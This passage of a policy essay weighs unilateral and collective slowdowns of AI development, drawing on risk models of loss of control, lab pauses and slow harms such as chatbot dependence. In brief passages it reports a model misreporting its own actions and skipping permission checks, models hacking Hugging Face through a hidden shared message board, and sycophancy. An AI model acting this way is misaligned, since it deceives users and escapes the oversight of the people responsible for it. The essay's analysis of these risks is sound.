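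Labs deciding together would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.25 percentage points, but a racing lab would require a reduction of at least 8.3 points. Competition for the market accounts for 7.5 of those points. This result is partly assumed, because Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research.

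In this scenario, three racing labs have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one of them almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs a little, from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance falls to 57%. If all three followed the same rule, it would fall to 6%. One lab slowing down alone therefore achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

When chatbots cause slow harms, a fault in one company's product doesn't hurt another company's users, so one company can reduce the total harm by holding back even if its rivals don't. If three companies of equal size sold equally harmful products and nobody switched, one company could remove a third of the harm by holding back. If four in five of its users switched to the other two, it would remove about 7%.

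### Evidence of pressure

Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pausing unilaterally if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The company argued in its revised policy that if careful developers paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November cited the change as a reason for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

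Anthropic's argument is reasonable if the danger comes from whoever builds the most capable model. It is weaker for slow harms, because a company can delay a companion feature without falling behind in research. The old commitment probably wouldn't have helped with slow harms either. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most developers' policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and compare them with test results, but a chatbot can make people dependent without crossing one of these thresholds.

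Competition also appears to have shortened testing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

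Cutting testing from six months to a week leaves no time for even a four-week trial with real users, like those that found users growing more attached to friendly chatbots. Six months was already too short to reveal a harm that takes eighteen months to appear.

The same month, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that the company might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly, but its requirements would still depend partly on what its least cautious rival did.

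### Evidence of restraint

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 without an agreement that its rivals would do the same. After internal tests of its upcoming model Astra, the company decided it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI described these steps on August 18. The company also reported "great cost and delays" to its research from tighter security, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

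Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any part of its development over safety. OpenAI had committed in its framework to pause at the threshold it had reached. The pause is some evidence against the view that unilateral commitments collapse under competition.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, *Wall Street Journal*). In internal tests, the model did worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks.

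Anthropic has also held back since it dropped its commitments. In November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had disclosed a training delay.

These decisions had little visible effect on how often the public got new models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after its previous main model, and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after that, which is the company's median interval. Without the cancellation, users would presumably have had GPT-6.1 in between. The August pause may also have delayed models that OpenAI hasn't released yet.

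OpenAI made both decisions in response to risks that it could find quickly, rather than harms that take months of use to develop. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the worrying results came from tests "over the past few days", and that the company had reached its conclusion the night before. The faults in GPT-6.1 also showed up before release.

One related failure stayed hidden for a long time. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to what was effectively a shared message board during months of training, and that OpenAI found out only after its models had hacked Hugging Face. Closer inspection could have caught this sooner because the models were already using the board, but it could not catch a latent harm, which has not yet produced anything to inspect.

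The closest example of a developer holding back because of a slow harm is Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s. The company gave up a valuable group of users without waiting for an industry-wide rule. But it did so thirteen months after the first lawsuit became public, so it may have been responding more to legal liability than to harm it foresaw.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several academics welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1. Fazl Barez of Oxford called for independent oversight so that such choices don't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield thought the aim should be enforceable limits set by governments rather than slowing down.

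### How far a year's lead goes

Even if American companies agreed to slow down, they would still have foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* that the United States leads China by four to eight months. But much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods that Americans discovered, so the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted.

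In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion to the racing paper, Gan (2026) works out what a developer could do with that year. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. Both numbers come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain about them. Gan notes that other forecasts of an AI catastrophe are lower, with median estimates of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

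The lab first spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research. If that research is as productive as the scenario assumes, each period of about three months halves the danger of all later models. The lab then resumes its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the lab puts the rest into safety.

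The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. They receive nothing in the first two years, because the lab doesn't serve them until month 30.

The next table sets this plan beside results from Gan's racing paper.

| Scenario | Months from start to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
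|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 | 75% |
| All labs slow down, but by no more than a year, with 5% of computing power on safety | 30 | 47% |
| A lab spends a year on safety research, then resumes | 30 | 8% |
| All labs slow down together, with no deadline | 69 | 6% |

The second and third plans both take an extra year, so most of the difference between them comes from how the labs use their computing power. These results come from an invented scenario and are not forecasts. Gan represents the rival only as a one-year deadline. The plan also assumes that the lab follows the rule and that safety lessons from early models still apply to later ones. If half of that knowledge were lost, the plan would need safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes.

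A year is much less useful against slow harms, because more chips don't make people develop dependence any sooner. In the first section's example, reports took six months to accumulate after the first cases appeared, so a year would be enough to recognise a harm only if its latency were six months or less. The measured lags are also longer than a year. OpenAI took about fifteen months from the release of GPT-4o to acknowledge the model's problems with delusions and suicidal users.

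If a lab served no customers for a year, researchers would learn nothing about the effects of new products, though they would learn more about old ones as cases caused by earlier use kept surfacing. If the lab instead kept serving its existing model during that year, researchers could at least finish a six-month trial before a successor arrived.

### Slowing down together

Since one company's restraint achieves so little in Gan's racing model, the obvious answer is for all of them to slow down. Amodei (2026) publicly calls for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom and arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, Vonk (2026) points out that only the first of the plan's three steps, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, commits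 Anthropic to anything. The other two depend on everyone else. Amodei (2026) followed up in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the first essay. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning. That company would therefore benefit from a slowdown that froze the companies' positions.

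On September 29, 2026, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed their first joint agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee, but the accord doesn't cover how fast they develop AI. Gan points out that it is voluntary and has no penalties, and that each lab gains as much from speeding up as before. In the racing model, forcing every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing faster.

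According to The Next Web, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed on November 30 that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. This is a serious objection to using perplexity as the measure, but not to a shared limit.

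Developers outside the agreement are another problem. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. If the leading companies halted, open models might match their current products within months, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Progress on open models could slow, though, if their developers had no newer American models to learn from.

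The three-month gap hardly matters for a harm such as emotional dependence. People became deeply attached to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the best open models are now far more capable, so someone who wants an affectionate chatbot can already build one. But most people use whatever the large companies offer by default, so those companies' decisions still affect far more users.

A different kind of openness could slow the race. Gan shows that if every lab published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. Releasing a model's weights months after building it is much less open than that.

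Competition law makes private agreements between developers risky. American authorities weigh the benefits of qualifying joint standards against the damage to competition, but they are far more hostile to agreements between rivals on prices or output. Gan thinks this distinction could allow safety standards and limits on the pace of research, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. A law firm Gan cites says even the accord's promise to "meet regularly to establish standards" may raise concerns.

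This is a problem for slow harms. An agreement to share test results looks like a safety standard, but it would do less to limit unseen harm than an agreement that no company will give a new model to more than a million people in its first year, which looks much more like a restriction on output. A government rule, such as the adaptive speed limit in the previous section, would avoid most of this problem.

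### Whether capability limits would reduce exposure

Nearly all of these proposals limit how capable the next model may be, or how much research goes into it. People would keep using today's products, and might use them more. The AI Futures Project's first option is a pause in which companies might have to use all their computing power to serve customers. Its second option would require them to devote at least 70% to customers and 25% to published safety research. Gan's scenario starts with 45% going to customers, so the two options would increase customers' computing power by about 120% and 55%, respectively.

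Some of that would go to uses such as coding that have little to do with companionship. But companies with spare chips would have a reason to offer longer conversations, more voice calls and better memory. If harm rises in proportion to use, a 55% increase in chatbot use would raise the first section's 1,000 harms a year to about 1,550.

The second option could also make models harder to fix. To stop companies from using their customers to speed up research, the AI Futures Project would have them agree not to train on customer data. A company could still study conversations that went wrong and write new tests based on them, but it couldn't train the next model on those conversations.

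Under a third option, companies could use a model to help with AI research only once it was at least nine months old. The AI Futures Project thinks the public would then probably get new models before the companies used them for research, and sees this as an advantage because society would have more time to respond. But if a model's harms take time to appear, the public could be exposed to them first.

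If a capability limit led companies to release fewer models, harms would be easier to trace because releases would be further apart. But companies could keep changing a model's personality without making it more capable. For example, the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering might have complied with any limit on perplexity.

Limiting products would reduce exposure more directly. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that developers should slow deployment when they haven't dealt with known risks, but continue the research needed to understand them. A company that slowed the release of a new companion feature while continuing this research would lose users but could keep up with its rivals in research.

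A government could also keep a cautious developer from losing users by applying the same limit to every chatbot sold in the country, including foreign ones. In the opening example, nobody could then switch to a rival's version of the feature, so a year's wait would prevent all $300 million of the harm instead of $60 million. The government wouldn't need China's agreement, but it would have little control over people who run downloaded models on their own computers.
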